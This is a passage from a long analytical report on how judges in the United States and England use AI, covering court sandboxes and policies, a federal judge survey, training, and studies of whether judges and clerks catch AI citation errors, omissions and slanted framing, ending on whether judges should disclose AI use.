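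NCSC also has a sandbox that already does part of what Ho and Martin propose. Judges and court staff can sign in with a Microsoft account, use an assistant based on ChatGPT, upload documents and try different models. In *AI sandbox*, NCSC promises that their data will stay in its protected cloud and that they will see a warning if they leave it for a commercial product. NCSC's consortium with the Thomson Reuters Institute created both the course and the sandbox, so they aren't free from vendors the way JAIC's meetings are. A judge who uses the sandbox also relies on NCSC's safeguards, which her own court may never have examined. This hardly matters if she uploads a public complaint from a closed case, but she should ask her court before uploading a confidential filing.

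### One policy for England and Wales

England and Wales has a single judiciary headed by the Lady Chief Justice, so it can adopt one approach for all its courts. On October 9, 2026, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary published its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, promising a "cautious but positive" approach. Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, issued it shortly before he was due to become Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice.

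The statement permits AI to support judicial work but forbids it to determine the outcome of a case. AI also may not displace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or exercise of discretion, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*. The judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work and "remains fully accountable" (quoted in Rose, 2026, *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*).

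Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the United Kingdom, protect it to the standard of a business contract and have web access switched off. A central steering group, chaired by the lead AI judge, must assess the legal, ethical, security and data risks of a new product or use before it can go ahead. The Judicial College provides training in person and online.

The statement mainly guides senior judges as they work with the court service and the Ministry of Justice to bring in AI. Separate guidance covers individual judges' conduct, and the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) extends it to clerks, judicial assistants and other support staff. So an intern in chambers would have had written rules to follow, unlike the intern who worked for Neals.

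So far the English courts have piloted AI on lower-risk work, including transcription, redaction, summaries and chronologies, and tested how much human checking the outputs need. Rose reports that lessons from the pilots shaped the statement but gives no error rates. The statement has the same weakness as the founders' distinction between support and decision, since even a chronology can influence how a judge assesses the evidence.

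Switching off web access leaves fewer ways for confidential material to get out and for outside facts to get in, although a model can still repeat facts from its training. But it also rules out AI agents that search the web and download documents for themselves, the tools Ho and Martin most want judges to see in action. The tools chosen in England are safer to use on real cases, but judges would learn more from a playground about what litigants are using. A court system could reasonably want both, kept separate.

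### Money, vendors and independence

Nobody could issue a statement like Birss's for every judge in the United States. Federal and state courts answer to different authorities, and the 94 federal districts run their IT separately. Ferrari and colleagues link this fragmentation to lower uptake of AI built for courts and to more local experiments.

Ho and Martin contrast the US with Brazil, where strong central leadership and a shared commitment to digital records helped courts adopt AI widely. Brazil prohibits some uses, such as predicting from personality traits whether a person will reoffend, and requires safeguards for others it considers high-risk. Its courts build their own generative AI systems within those rules. This suggests that a judiciary can share rules without making everyone use the same tool. But Ho and Martin say US courts still struggle with staffing and document management,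 and they would have to fix those problems first.

Katherine Forrest, a retired federal judge who now co-chairs a law firm's AI group, told Law360 that some courts lack the funds for vetted tools or dedicated IT staff. Stanford's costs and the Los Angeles contract suggest that a large shared system could be affordable, but that a small court might not be able to afford a specialist product on its own.

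Public contracts also move slowly compared with AI. The companies behind Learned Hand's models will probably replace them, perhaps more than once, before the Los Angeles pilot ends, so results from the first months may be a poor guide to what the court would then be buying. A playground makes switching models easier, because the court keeps its own interface and can connect a new model to it. Ho and Martin also recommend buying for the whole judiciary to get better terms, but they concede that even a contract of that size might be worth less to an AI company than one with a mid-sized business that employs many engineers.

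Judges who use court-run tools would still depend on AI companies. The courts in New Jersey and Los Angeles both use models that outside companies built, and the playground would too. With a good contract, a court can control what happens to a judge's data, but the company still decides how to train the model.

A judiciary could avoid some of this by running a model on its own computers. South Korea's Supreme Court is developing one for sentencing, trained on internal court data, at a cost of more than $7 million. Ho and Martin think this is probably beyond US courts, which would also have to use open models instead of the strongest ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. They note that open models seem to be catching up, which could weaken this objection.

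A court-run AI site that records prompts for later study would also store judges' unfinished thoughts about pending cases. Keeping those records from AI companies would not be enough to protect judicial independence, because a chief judge or court administrator could also learn a lot from them. Judges who suspect that someone is reading their questions may ask fewer or go back to personal accounts. A court could let each judge control her own history and collect only the errors she chooses to report.

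Whoever controls the list of approved tools also has some power over how judges work, which may be partly why Rodriguez would rather leave the choice to judges. England addresses this by having a judge chair the steering group, but the Ministry of Justice, which is sometimes a party in court cases, still has a role in adopting the tools.

### What the consortium can add

JAIC's founders don't treat discussion among judges as a substitute for court-run AI tools, training and policies. Rodriguez, for example, is working toward an AI tool for his own district.

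His plan is a smaller version of the central approach. Ho and Martin want the judiciary to negotiate as a whole because separate courts have less bargaining power, and his plan shares that weakness. Rodriguez's project could become the start of a shared system if other districts join it, but districts that build their own will each have to vet a product and negotiate terms. JAIC could help by putting judges from different districts in touch before their courts sign contracts.

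The consortium's pop-ins already resemble the sharing sessions that Ho and Martin propose, and have the advantage of crossing court boundaries. But they leave out law clerks, who may be typing the prompts, and they leave no record. Ho and Martin want a failure in one chambers to become "institutional knowledge". JAIC's privacy makes it easier for a judge to admit that an AI summary misled her, but it also means that anyone who missed the meeting will find it harder to learn from her mistake. Members could write up such errors without names or case details and share them through Braswell's proposed resource bank or the information-sharing site that the Administrative Office's task force has been considering.

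## How many federal judges use AI and what training they get

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna et al., 2026) reports that 61.6 percent of the federal judges who replied to a December 2025 survey had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, and 22.4 percent used one weekly or daily. The survey is the best evidence on both judges' use of AI and their training. Their use matters to the debate because keeping AI out of chambers is a more realistic goal if most judges have never used it than if most already rely on it. Training matters because a forum like JAIC is more useful if courts aren't teaching judges about AI themselves.

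Rodriguez, one of the paper's five authors, promotes both AI use and training for judges, so he has an interest in the results. But researchers at Northwestern University ran the survey, and only they saw the raw answers. The questionnaire's opening page named two Northwestern professors and the New York City Bar Association, not Rodriguez, so his involvement probably had little effect on who replied.

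### Who answered

Jaitley and colleagues listed 1,738 active federal judges, leaving out those on senior status, who are semi-retired but often still hear cases. They sorted the judges into four types and randomly picked about 29 percent of each, for a stratified sample of 502. They emailed the survey on December 2, sent three reminders and closed it on December 19 with 112 replies, a response rate of 22.3 percent.

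The table shows the answers by type of judge. Bankruptcy judges, who handle insolvency cases in units of the district courts, were the most likely to reply. The figures for appeals judges are calculated from the survey's totals.

| | Replies | Have used a listed AI tool | Use one weekly or daily | Formally prohibit AI in chambers | Attended their court's AI training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | 31 of 92 | 65% | 32% | 7% | 37% |
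| Magistrate | 32 of 177 | 63% | 22% | 27% | 40% |
| District | 43 of 182 | 53% | 14% | 26% | 17% |
| Appeals | 6 of 51 | all 6 | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

Bankruptcy judges seem more than twice as likely as district judges to use AI regularly, but this compares ten judges with six. The six appeals judges are too few to generalize from.

### Tools and tasks

The survey listed 12 products. Westlaw's AI research tools were the most popular, with 38 percent of respondents having used them, followed by ChatGPT (29 percent) and CoCounsel (21 percent). Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini had 15 percent each. Only one judge had used Claude, the model behind Rodriguez's voting-rights test, and only rarely. Judges also used the legal products more regularly, with about 13 percent of respondents using Westlaw's AI weekly or daily and fewer than 5 percent using ChatGPT that often. LawNext's *Survey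 Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) puts daily use of any tool at 5.4 percent.

Among the 110 judges who answered this question, the most common uses of AI were legal research (30 percent) and document review (15.5 percent). Only two said they used it to draft documents filed in cases. Five used it to "inform decisions" and two to "make decisions", though nobody asked those two what they meant. Thomsen (2026), in *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds*, writes that the vast majority said their AI use "doesn't touch their rulings". That is an overstatement, because a judge who uses AI for legal research may well rely on the results when ruling.

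The answers to this question also cast some doubt on the main result. About 51 percent of judges chose "I don't use AI in my work", although only 38.4 percent had said that they never used any of the 12 products. Fifteen judges said they didn't use AI after reporting that they used at least one of the products, including three who had reported using one every week. Jaitley and colleagues suggest that these judges made a mistake or use AI too rarely to count it. Some may also not think of Westlaw's features as AI, since the survey didn't define the term. The share of users is therefore 62 percent based on the product list, but 49 percent based on this question. The higher figure is probably the better measure of how many respondents had tried AI, because a list of products helps people remember what they have used.

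Judges reported slightly more AI use by their staff than by themselves, and 40 percent said that people in their chambers used it for legal research. The true figure may be higher, because some judges said they didn't know what their staff did, and Neals wouldn't have known about his intern's use of ChatGPT either.

### How far the 62 percent can be trusted

If the 112 judges were a simple random sample of all active federal judges, the 95 percent margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.616 × 0.384 ÷ 112), or about 9 points, so the true share would probably be between 53 and 71 percent.

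The 502 judges invited were chosen at random, but 390 didn't reply, and the margin of error doesn't account for the possibility that they differ from the 112 who did. Of those who replied, 69 had used a listed tool, so the share among all 502 could be anywhere from about 14 percent, if none of the 390 had ever used one, to about 91 percent, if all of them had.

Both of these bounds are extreme. The share would be 14 percent only if none of the 390 judges who didn't reply had ever tried any of the 12 products, including the AI in a database that many of them open every day. It would be 91 percent only if every judge in the sample who had never tried one answered the survey. The share would fall to half if about 47 percent of the 390 had used a tool, which is only 15 points lower than the rate among those who replied. A difference of that size is quite possible.

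The survey probably overstates how many judges use AI. People are more likely to answer a survey about something that interests them, and a judge who doesn't use AI may feel that she has nothing to report. Four judges emailed the researchers to say they didn't use AI and answered no other questions. Others like them may have deleted the invitation.

The survey may also have understated AI use. It required an email address and arrived about six weeks after the New Jersey and Mississippi judges' explanations became public. A judge who used ChatGPT against her court's rules might have kept quiet or answered "never". Still, the most common use was AI research in Westlaw, which few judges would be embarrassed to admit. The 61.6 percent figure seems more likely to be too high than too low, though Jaitley and colleagues don't take a position.

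The uneven response rates among types of judge matter much less. Weighting the answers to match the actual mix of judges gives about 63 percent, or 59 percent without the six appeals judges.

Daniel Linna, who co-led the study, said in Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* that a random sample is a good basis for conclusions about all federal judges, "subject to the limitations of any survey". Some news reports left out that qualification. Thomsen's headline refers to "most federal judges", and Law360 wrote that more than half of the country's federal judges were at least experimenting with AI.

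The survey supports the claim that about six in ten of the federal judges who replied in December 2025 had used an AI tool at work. Saying that more than half of federal judges *use* AI goes beyond that, because it counts judges who have barely tried it. Of the 69 users, 22 said they used AI only "rarely". The other users, 42 percent of respondents, used it at least once a month.

That figure is now a year old, and AI use is changing quickly. The State Bar of Texas' *Texas Attorneys AI Use More Than Doubled Since 2024* (2026) reports that the share of Texas lawyers who use AI rose from 30 percent in 2024 to 62 percent in 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) reported in March that federal judges were increasingly exploring AI for jury instructions, procedural histories and hearing questions. Anthony Porcelli, a magistrate judge in Florida,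 had used it during a hearing to research a question that had just come up. The next month, Michael Navin of the National Center for State Courts was more cautious, saying in the center's *NCSC’s national leadership on AI in the courts draws major media attention* that adoption "is real, but it's early". Most federal judges may well have used AI at work by now, but nobody has published a survey that could confirm it.

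### Judges who already abstain

Between 40 and 50 percent of respondents, depending on the question, were not using AI in their work in late 2025. Some judges had deliberately chosen not to use it. One let her law clerks try CoCounsel, then agreed with them that the risks outweighed the benefits and banned AI for case research and decisions. Another uses AI every day at home but never on cases. Outside work, 38 percent of respondents used AI weekly or daily, far more than used it that often in chambers.

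Other judges didn't use AI because their courts hadn't allowed or supplied it. One wanted to use the AI in Lexis or Westlaw but said that it "is not yet allowed", and another planned to use approved tools as soon as the district got them. Such judges will probably start using AI once they can, so the share of judges who didn't use it in 2025 overstates how many object to it on principle.

A third of respondents permitted their chambers staff to use AI, including 7 percent who encouraged it. Another 20 percent formally prohibited it, 18 percent discouraged it without a formal ban, and 24 percent had no official policy. The rest had no staff. Judges in opposite categories could have similar rules. One who "permitted and encouraged" AI allowed it only inside Westlaw or Lexis, to summarize large amounts of material, while another who "formally prohibited" it let clerks use Westlaw's AI for legal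 research.

Almost none of the judges in this survey used AI to draft rulings, so a rule against doing so would have changed little in their own work. It would be harder to introduce a rule against using AI for legal research, because that was the most common use.

Respondents were almost evenly split between optimism and concern about AI in the judiciary. Magistrate judges, the group Braswell belongs to, leaned toward optimism, 47 percent to 30 percent. District and bankruptcy judges leaned slightly toward concern. Half of the bankruptcy judges were concerned, even though they reported the most regular use of AI.

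### Who gets training

Jaitley and colleagues also asked whether "the court administration" had provided training on AI tools. About 45 percent of judges said no, 16 percent weren't sure, and 39 percent said yes. Twenty-nine percent of all respondents had attended training, roughly three-quarters of those who said it was provided.

Fewer than half of the judges said they had not been offered AI training, although the paper's heading for this result is "AI Training Has Not Been Offered to Most Judges". The heading is true only if the judges who were unsure had no offer either, and some of them may have overlooked an email offering it. District judges were the most likely to be unsure, at 24 percent, and only 17 percent had attended training.

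Jaitley and colleagues take the high attendance as a sign of unmet demand. They may be right, but judges who attended a session are more likely to remember the offer than judges who ignored it, and judges interested in AI were probably more likely to answer the survey. The question also didn't cover the length or content of the training, and a judge who had taken an outside course might have answered no.

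The written comments are better evidence that judges want help. "We need training," one wrote. Another threatened to fire anyone caught using AI but would reconsider if the whole team had training. A third banned generative AI in chambers but was following another federal judge's experiments with it, and explained, "I'm going to school on him." JAIC launched a month later, and its founders had in mind something much like this, with judges learning from a colleague's trials and mistakes.

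The founders announced JAIC in January and the survey paper came out in the spring, so it is doubtful that the consortium was a response to the training gaps the survey found, as Axios presents it. Rodriguez could have seen early results, but Braswell traces the group to her newsletter. The survey is better read as independent support for the idea that judges need somewhere to learn about AI, though not necessarily JAIC. Liam O'Grady, a federal judge in Virginia until 2023, told Axios that for his generation AI is "like learning a new language when you're 60 or 70 years old".

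### Thirteen early adopters

In a smaller study of how judges use AI, the National Center for State Courts' AI Policy Consortium interviewed 13 state and federal judges from 10 states for an hour each in October and November 2025. According to the center's *Judicial use of generative AI*, they ranged from trial judges to chief justices. All 13 used generative AI, but the researchers had chosen them as early adopters, so the study doesn't show how common AI use is among judges.

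The judges used AI mainly for work outside their cases, such as brainstorming speeches, planning educational events and updating staff training. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* reports that some also used AI in their cases to summarize documents, suggest questions for oral argument or draft an opinion after they had decided the case. A few were exploring how AI could make court rules and forms easier for self-represented litigants to understand. All of the judges insisted that a judge must make the decision.

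Several compared AI to a judicial intern and gave it only questions whose general answer they already knew. This is close to Braswell's test of risk, but it limits how much time AI can save because the judge has to know the answer first. Several of the 13 avoided AI for legal research because checking its results took as long as doing the research themselves.

That is surprising because research was the most common use in the Northwestern survey. Its respondents may have encountered fewer errors because they preferred products built on legal databases, or they may have checked less. Neither study measured how much time judges spent checking.

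Hallucinations were the biggest worry for most of the 13, many of whom had seen an AI tool cite a fictitious case or misdescribe a real one. They also worried about:

- leaks of confidential information, especially in cases involving children;
- public distrust of judges who use AI;
- young lawyers losing skills, or never learning them;
- job losses among court transcribers, clerks and new graduates;
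- a flood of AI-written filings from people without lawyers.

Some judges dealt with the privacy risk by using AI only in "private or incognito" modes. If they meant a browser's incognito window, that would keep the chat out of the browser's history, but the AI company would still receive everything they typed. Even early adopters could use training on this. The judges asked for help writing prompts and spotting errors, and wanted to hear how other courts were using AI.

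### State judges

No survey of state judges is as careful as the Northwestern one. The closest is the Thomson Reuters Institute's *Staffing, Operations & Technology* (2026), an online survey that the institute and NCSC published in August. Its 116 respondents include administrators, clerks and technology staff as well as judges, and the published account doesn't include a response rate or any indication that the sample was random. Thomson Reuters sells AI products to courts.

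About half of the judges and law clerks in the survey used AI for legal research. An overwhelming majority of all respondents used AI in some way, mostly through public products like ChatGPT, whereas the federal judges preferred legal tools. The difference may partly reflect what courts supply. More than seven in ten respondents said their court had neither built AI into its operations nor planned to in the next year, and staff without an approved tool are more likely to turn to a public one.

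Training was about as common as in the federal survey. In 2026, 39 percent of respondents said their court provided it, up from the year before, but only 11 percent said their court both provided it and required it for their role. It is harder to tell how fast AI use has grown. The Thomson Reuters Institute (2025) reported that 17 percent of court professionals said their court was using generative AI, and in 2026 slightly more than 10 percent said their court had integrated AI tools into its work. The two questions differ too much for the lower figure to show a decline.

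Judges and law clerks guessed that AI would save them a little over two hours a week in 2026 and eight hours a week within five years. Some judges already depend on it. One who had lost a law clerk to funding problems was using AI to transcribe hearings and compare them with the law. Losing the clerk also left that judge with one less person to catch the AI's mistakes.

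## Whether a judge's checks catch AI errors and bias

JAIC's founders rely on judges and their staff to catch an AI tool's mistakes, but some mistakes are much easier to catch than others. Judges and staff can detect an invented case by looking up its citation, but nothing in the output shows that the tool left out a witness. The table matches four faults with the phases of Schlegel's routine that could expose them.

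| Fault | What a reader of the AI's work sees | Phases that could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | A citation that matches no real case | Final AI review; cite check by people |
| Real case misdescribed | A genuine citation with a false holding or quotation | Final AI review; cite check, if someone reads the case |
| Omitted fact or argument | Nothing unusual | Initial human review; questions about what each side ignores |
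| Slanted framing | An accurate, fluent account | Initial human review; request for the best argument on each side |

The checks near the end of the routine deal with false citations, but a judge has to catch omissions and slant near the beginning, before she has absorbed the AI's version of the case.

### Invented and misdescribed cases

The hallucination rate of 17 to 33 percent for legal research products comes from tests of products that are now about two years old. The 2026 studies measure different things. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, then checked the more than 8,000 citations the models produced. They counted a citation as false if the case didn't exist or if its name and number belonged to different cases.

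About a quarter of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23 percent with a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57 percent with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. At that rate, a draft with 20 citations would contain one or two false ones. OpenAI has released stronger models since, so the rate may be different for a judge today. But the newer models in the study also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, so there was more to check.

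A real case cited for the wrong point is harder to catch than an invented one. Advocate's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out that such a citation passes KeyCite, Westlaw's citation checker, and that someone who skims the case may find that it concerns a related area of law.

AI can help with this check but isn't reliable enough to replace a person. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from appeal briefs filed before ChatGPT existed, added some AI-written case descriptions, and asked AI agents to find the errors. GPT-5 found 84 percent of them. It caught 95 percent of the altered quotations and 83 percent of the misstated holdings, but only 53 percent of the wrong page numbers, partly because free databases often lack official page numbers. About six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's coding agent, found 63 percent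 of the errors but gave false alarms only about a quarter of the time.

At least half of the excerpts contained an error. In a carefully written draft with very few errors, an even larger share of the warnings would be false, and a clerk who has already dismissed ten warnings may well dismiss the next one.

Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, made the task easier by giving seven models the full text of an opinion from New York's highest court and a short claim about it. Across all the models, 4.3 percent of the claims that the opinion contradicted passed as supported, compared with 15.4 percent of the claims it didn't address. The models were therefore much better at detecting contradictions than missing support.

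The 15.4 percent figure slightly overstates the models' errors. One claim that Demir and Canbaz counted as unsupported described a crime in plain English where the opinion gave only the section number, a difference that would hardly matter to a judge. The figure is also an average across models that varied widely. Llama 3.3 accepted nearly half of the unsupported claims, while Gemini 3 Flash, which had also helped build the test, accepted fewer than 4 percent.

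Only eight of the 3,396 claims fooled all seven models. A judge could therefore improve Schlegel's final AI review by drafting with one company's model and running the review on another's. Someone would still have to read the cases, but would have a better idea of where to start.

### What a polished memo leaves out

In *From Process to Evidence*, Williams (2026), who works at a New York appeals court, distinguishes errors of commission, which appear in the text, from errors of omission, which don't. Williams argues that finding an omission requires redoing the work the tool was supposed to do.

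In a 2026 demonstration, Ho and Martin showed how this can happen even with a strong model. They asked Claude Fable 5 to analyze the federal Council on Environmental Quality's repeal of its environmental review regulations. The agent had to find public comments objecting that the council lacked legal authority or that people had relied on the old rules, and then assess whether the council had answered them adequately. In 18 minutes it found a docket of 88,800 comments, planned its searches, went through more than 500,000 words and wrote a memo with quotations and precise citations.

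Ho and Martin called the memo "a strikingly useful starting point", but when they looked at the agent's steps, they found it had retrieved only the top ten results for each search, apparently to save money. They suggest that such an agent might search for "law professors" but not "Sierra Club" and miss an objection that only the Sierra Club had raised.

Suppose a judge receives this memo in a lawsuit over the repeal. Her clerk opens every cited comment and confirms that the quotations appear there. The judge asks the tool for the best argument against the council, and it builds one from the comments it has already retrieved. She has read the briefs herself, but nobody in chambers can read 88,800 comments. The ten-result limit is visible only in the log of the agent's searches, and none of Schlegel's ten phases includes checking that log. She could add that step fairly easily by asking what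 the agent searched for, how many results each search returned and how many it opened.

An ordinary lawsuit also offers some protection that Williams doesn't consider. The lawyers on each side have already searched the record for whatever helps their client, so a judge can compare the AI memo with their briefs. If the Sierra Club is a party, its lawyers will probably mention its objection. This protection is weakest when one side has no lawyer or never appears, and those litigants are also the least likely to notice the omission in the ruling.

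In another of Ho and Martin's tests, Stanford's statute-searching tool, STARA, repeated a survey from a 2010 dissent by Justice Stephen Breyer, whose 43-page appendix listed federal officials the president could remove only for cause. STARA took less than an hour to do what had presumably taken Breyer's chambers days. It found 93 percent of the agency heads he had identified as protected, and at least eight more provisions that plausibly belonged on the list. One of them protected the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, and the Supreme Court struck it down about a decade after the dissent. Comparing the two lists revealed omissions in both that nobody could have found by proofreading either one alone.

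In August 2026, Ho and Martin asked Westlaw's AI survey tool to compare several states' open-meetings laws. It gave no answer for Tennessee, and for Pennsylvania it analyzed a pension-funding law instead. Claude Fable 5 gave a substantially more complete and accurate answer for at least seven of ten states, but left out Tennessee's penalties for violations. A judge would notice the blank entry for Tennessee, but probably not the missing penalties in an otherwise good answer.

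Better writing makes AI errors harder to catch. Ho and Martin cite a blinded study in which contract law professors preferred AI answers to other professors' answers in about 75 percent of comparisons. The professors rated 3.5 percent of the AI answers as harmful, compared with nearly 40 percent of the answers from one human colleague. That second comparison is unfair to professors in general because it sets the AI average against a single person. Williams adds that the study measured which answer experts thought was better for students, not whether it was correct by a known standard. The study is good evidence that experts find AI's legal explanations convincing, which is welcome only if the explanations are correct and complete.

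### Whether people correct the machine

No published experiment seems to have given judges AI memos with planted errors and counted how many they caught. The nearest study, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), used law students to test an AI assistant on debt-collection cases from Los Angeles in which the defendant had not responded. Because no one files an opposing brief in these cases, court staff have to find the defects themselves.

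The researchers trained 66 students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. The assistant answered specific questions, such as whether the debt was too old to sue over, and linked every answer to a passage in the file. Students who used it answered correctly about 5 percentage points more often and took 26 percent less time per question. They caught most of its mistakes but sometimes accepted a wrong answer on a question that unaided students got right.

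This is encouraging for the founders' view, but the students had a much easier job than a judge reading a bench memo. They had a list of seven requirements to check and a link to the evidence for each, while a memo doesn't come with a list of everything it should contain. The students also missed half of the six cases with gaps in the record of who had owned the debt, whether or not they used the AI assistant.

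The format of the AI's help seems to matter a great deal. Worledge and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which 206 law students read legal complaints with AI summaries or AI highlighting. Highlighting cut their reading time by 30 percent with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. They also cite research showing that an AI system's free-form explanations can make people more likely to accept bad advice, whereas links to evidence can help them reject it. This is a reason for caution about Schlegel's phase of questioning the tool, since a judge may learn more by asking where in the record something appears than by asking for an explanation.

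Human review without AI is also flawed. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the Los Angeles court had ruled for the debt collector and found that 4 percent had defects that should have prevented any judgment. Court attorneys there spend about four minutes on each case. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, lists studies of anchoring, confirmation bias and hindsight bias among jurors and judges working without AI. A fair test would compare a judge using AI with the same judge working without it on an ordinary busy day.

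The largest experiment with judges took place in Pakistan, where Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups. One received an AI assistant and training in how to use it, another received the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and a control group took only the general course. Judges trained to use the assistant sent it about 212 prompts each, while those who received it with the general course sent about 25.

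Districts with more of the trained judges resolved more cases. The estimated increase was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3 percent, in a district with the median share of trained judges. Appeals per resolved case fell very slightly. An AI evaluator preferred the trained judges' later opinions to their earlier ones 59 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent in the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the evaluator in about 71 percent of comparisons, about as often as they agreed with each other.

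These results make it less likely that AI caused a general collapse in quality, but they provide little evidence about whether judges catch its errors. A litigant can appeal only over an error that someone notices, and it is too early to know how many of the appeals will succeed. The judges also submitted the opinions as coursework and may have picked good ones. Mehmood and colleagues didn't report how many false citations or omissions the judges caught. Their most useful finding for JAIC may be that targeted training led judges to use AI more for improving text and less for open-ended legal questions, where its answers are harder to verify.

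Some evidence on when reviewers miss errors comes from education. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), education experts reviewed student work that had been given a deliberately wrong score, and were told that the score came from either a person or an AI system. When the score was too harsh, the experts' corrected scores were 22 percent further from the right one if they thought the original came from AI than if they thought it came from a person. When it was too lenient, the label made no measurable difference. One of the researchers said in *AI blind spot* (Monash University, 2026) that human oversight tends to be assumed to work "instead of being tested".

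The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people who reviewed AI suggestions while labeling data. They were less likely to fix a mistake when fixing it took extra work, or when they had a favorable view of AI. Neither study involved judges, but chambers have the same problem, because approving a fluent paragraph takes a moment and finding the right page of the precedent behind it takes several minutes.

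People can also trust AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that the predictions did not improve their performance on average. A judge could trust AI too much or too little, and telling her to be more skeptical would correct only the first mistake.

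### Slant in AI legal research

In her August essay, Braswell wrote that AI systems that mix a judge's biases with their own are "far more dangerous than hallucinations", such as invented cases.

In her employment discrimination example, the tool relies on articles from the defense side. Every sentence in its answer might be accurate, but the answer could still explain the employer's defenses in detail and cover only briefly the ways an employee can prove her case. A cite check wouldn't reveal this imbalance, which Butler quotes Braswell calling "a subtle tilt in perspective".

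Ho and Martin observed a similar effect when they had a model write questions for a mock appeals argument. An issue that took up about half of the briefs also took up about half of the questions, though judges often use oral argument to ask about what the lawyers avoided. This lends some support to Rodriguez's suspicion that his tool favored the plaintiffs' legal test because they had filed more briefs. A model that gives more weight to whatever fills more pages would tend to favor the side that can afford to file more.

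The judge can also introduce the slant. In the mock argument, Ho and Martin's model accepted a misreading of *Holder*, a precedent on deference to the government in national security cases. A judge who misremembers a precedent may therefore get a well-argued answer built on her own mistake.

Braswell wrote that her self-made checkpoints, such as asking for contrary views, "work imperfectly and inconsistently" and depend on the judge knowing how to set them up and remembering to use them. She wants companies to build better ones into their products. For example, a tool might record a judge's first instinct and show it to her later, or put her description of the issue beside the parties' to see whether she has copied one of them.

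No one has published a test of Braswell's prompts or of these proposed designs. She acknowledges that a bad checkpoint could reinforce a first instinct instead of testing it, and says that designers should validate checkpoints. A more basic problem is that a judge who asks for contrary views after the tool has answered has already seen the employer's version presented as the normal one. Braswell cites a study of 167 federal magistrate judges in which anchoring and framing influenced decisions. Asking for the employee's and employer's frameworks in separate chats might work better, but that is also untested.

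A test wouldn't be hard to design. Researchers could take closed employment cases, ask a tool for the legal framework with and without Braswell's prompts, and have lawyers from both sides grade the answers without knowing which ones used the prompts. They would need to repeat the test for each major model, because the reruns of Posner and Saran's "Judge AI" experiment showed that a model's leanings can change with its version and settings.

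### Experienced reviewers and new clerks

In *Beyond “Human in the Loop”*, Schlegel objects to letting just any human check AI's work, and he writes that this objection is particularly important when AI helps draft legal documents, including judicial opinions.

The argument is strongest for omissions and slant. An inexperienced clerk can discover that a case doesn't exist, but may need to have handled several discrimination cases to notice that an account of the law leaves out the employee's best way to win. An experienced judge also knows which areas of law have changed recently. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), a study of AI and Indian law, found that models' confident errors peaked at 31.7 percent on recent changes to statutes. A judge who remembered the change would be much more likely to question the answer.

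But nobody has shown that experienced judges catch more AI errors than new clerks do. The Indian study surveyed only law students (380 of them) and left the effect of professional experience to future research. Students who had come across fabricated citations reported checking more often, which suggests that experience of AI's failures may matter as well as legal experience. The education experts and radiologists misjudged AI's advice despite knowing their fields, while the law students in the default-judgment study caught most of the AI's errors after a short course, when given clear questions and links to the evidence.

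Chambers could have clerks open every cited case, find every quotation and compare every factual statement with the record. Clerks who list the main issues and witnesses before seeing the AI memo can also check it for gaps against their list. The judge, or a career clerk who knows the field, should then decide whether the memo is complete and fair, which neither can do from the memo alone.

A judge can also test her own chambers' checks. She could take an AI memo from a closed case, remove an important witness, change one holding and see what her clerks find. A few such exercises wouldn't produce a reliable error rate, but they would give new clerks some practice at finding AI's mistakes before they have to do it in a live case.

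## Whether judges should make their AI use public

When a judge misses an AI error, the parties might still catch it. They know the case best, but they may not know that AI was used. Most American judges seem to have no duty to tell them. California's guidelines and the federal courts' interim guidance only ask judges to consider disclosure, though Dixon and colleagues warn that local rules may require it.

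### Braswell's case against a duty to disclose

Braswell and Cyphert both rejected mandatory disclosure in the webinar that Butler describes. "It creates a chilling effect," Braswell said, at a time when judges need to use AI to learn about it. She would rather judges explain voluntarily how they use AI, so that the public comes to understand it. Cyphert agreed, saying that nobody can assess the risks and benefits of a technology they don't understand.

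The chilling effect is plausible. A notice that AI helped with a ruling gives the losing side something to complain about, so a cautious judge might decide that a faster timeline isn't worth the trouble. Nobody seems to have measured how many judges would react this way. The argument from learning is also limited, because if the duty applied only to pending cases, judges could still experiment on closed ones without disclosing it.

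Braswell has followed her own advice by describing her methods in essays, interviews and webinars. But parties can't learn from a judge's general account how she used AI in their case. Rodriguez has been unusually open about his AI use, yet Judge Jones still couldn't tell whether he had been talking about the case before her. Voluntary disclosure also makes judges' AI use look more careful than it is, since careful judges have the most to gain from explaining what they do.

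### Judges who have told the parties

Some judges have described their AI use in the ruling itself. The UK tribunal judge whom Schlegel praised did so in a tax case, and Newsom did so in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, a 2024 appeal about whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". Newsom asked ChatGPT the question and published the exchange in a concurring opinion, so anyone could criticize his wording or try the question again.

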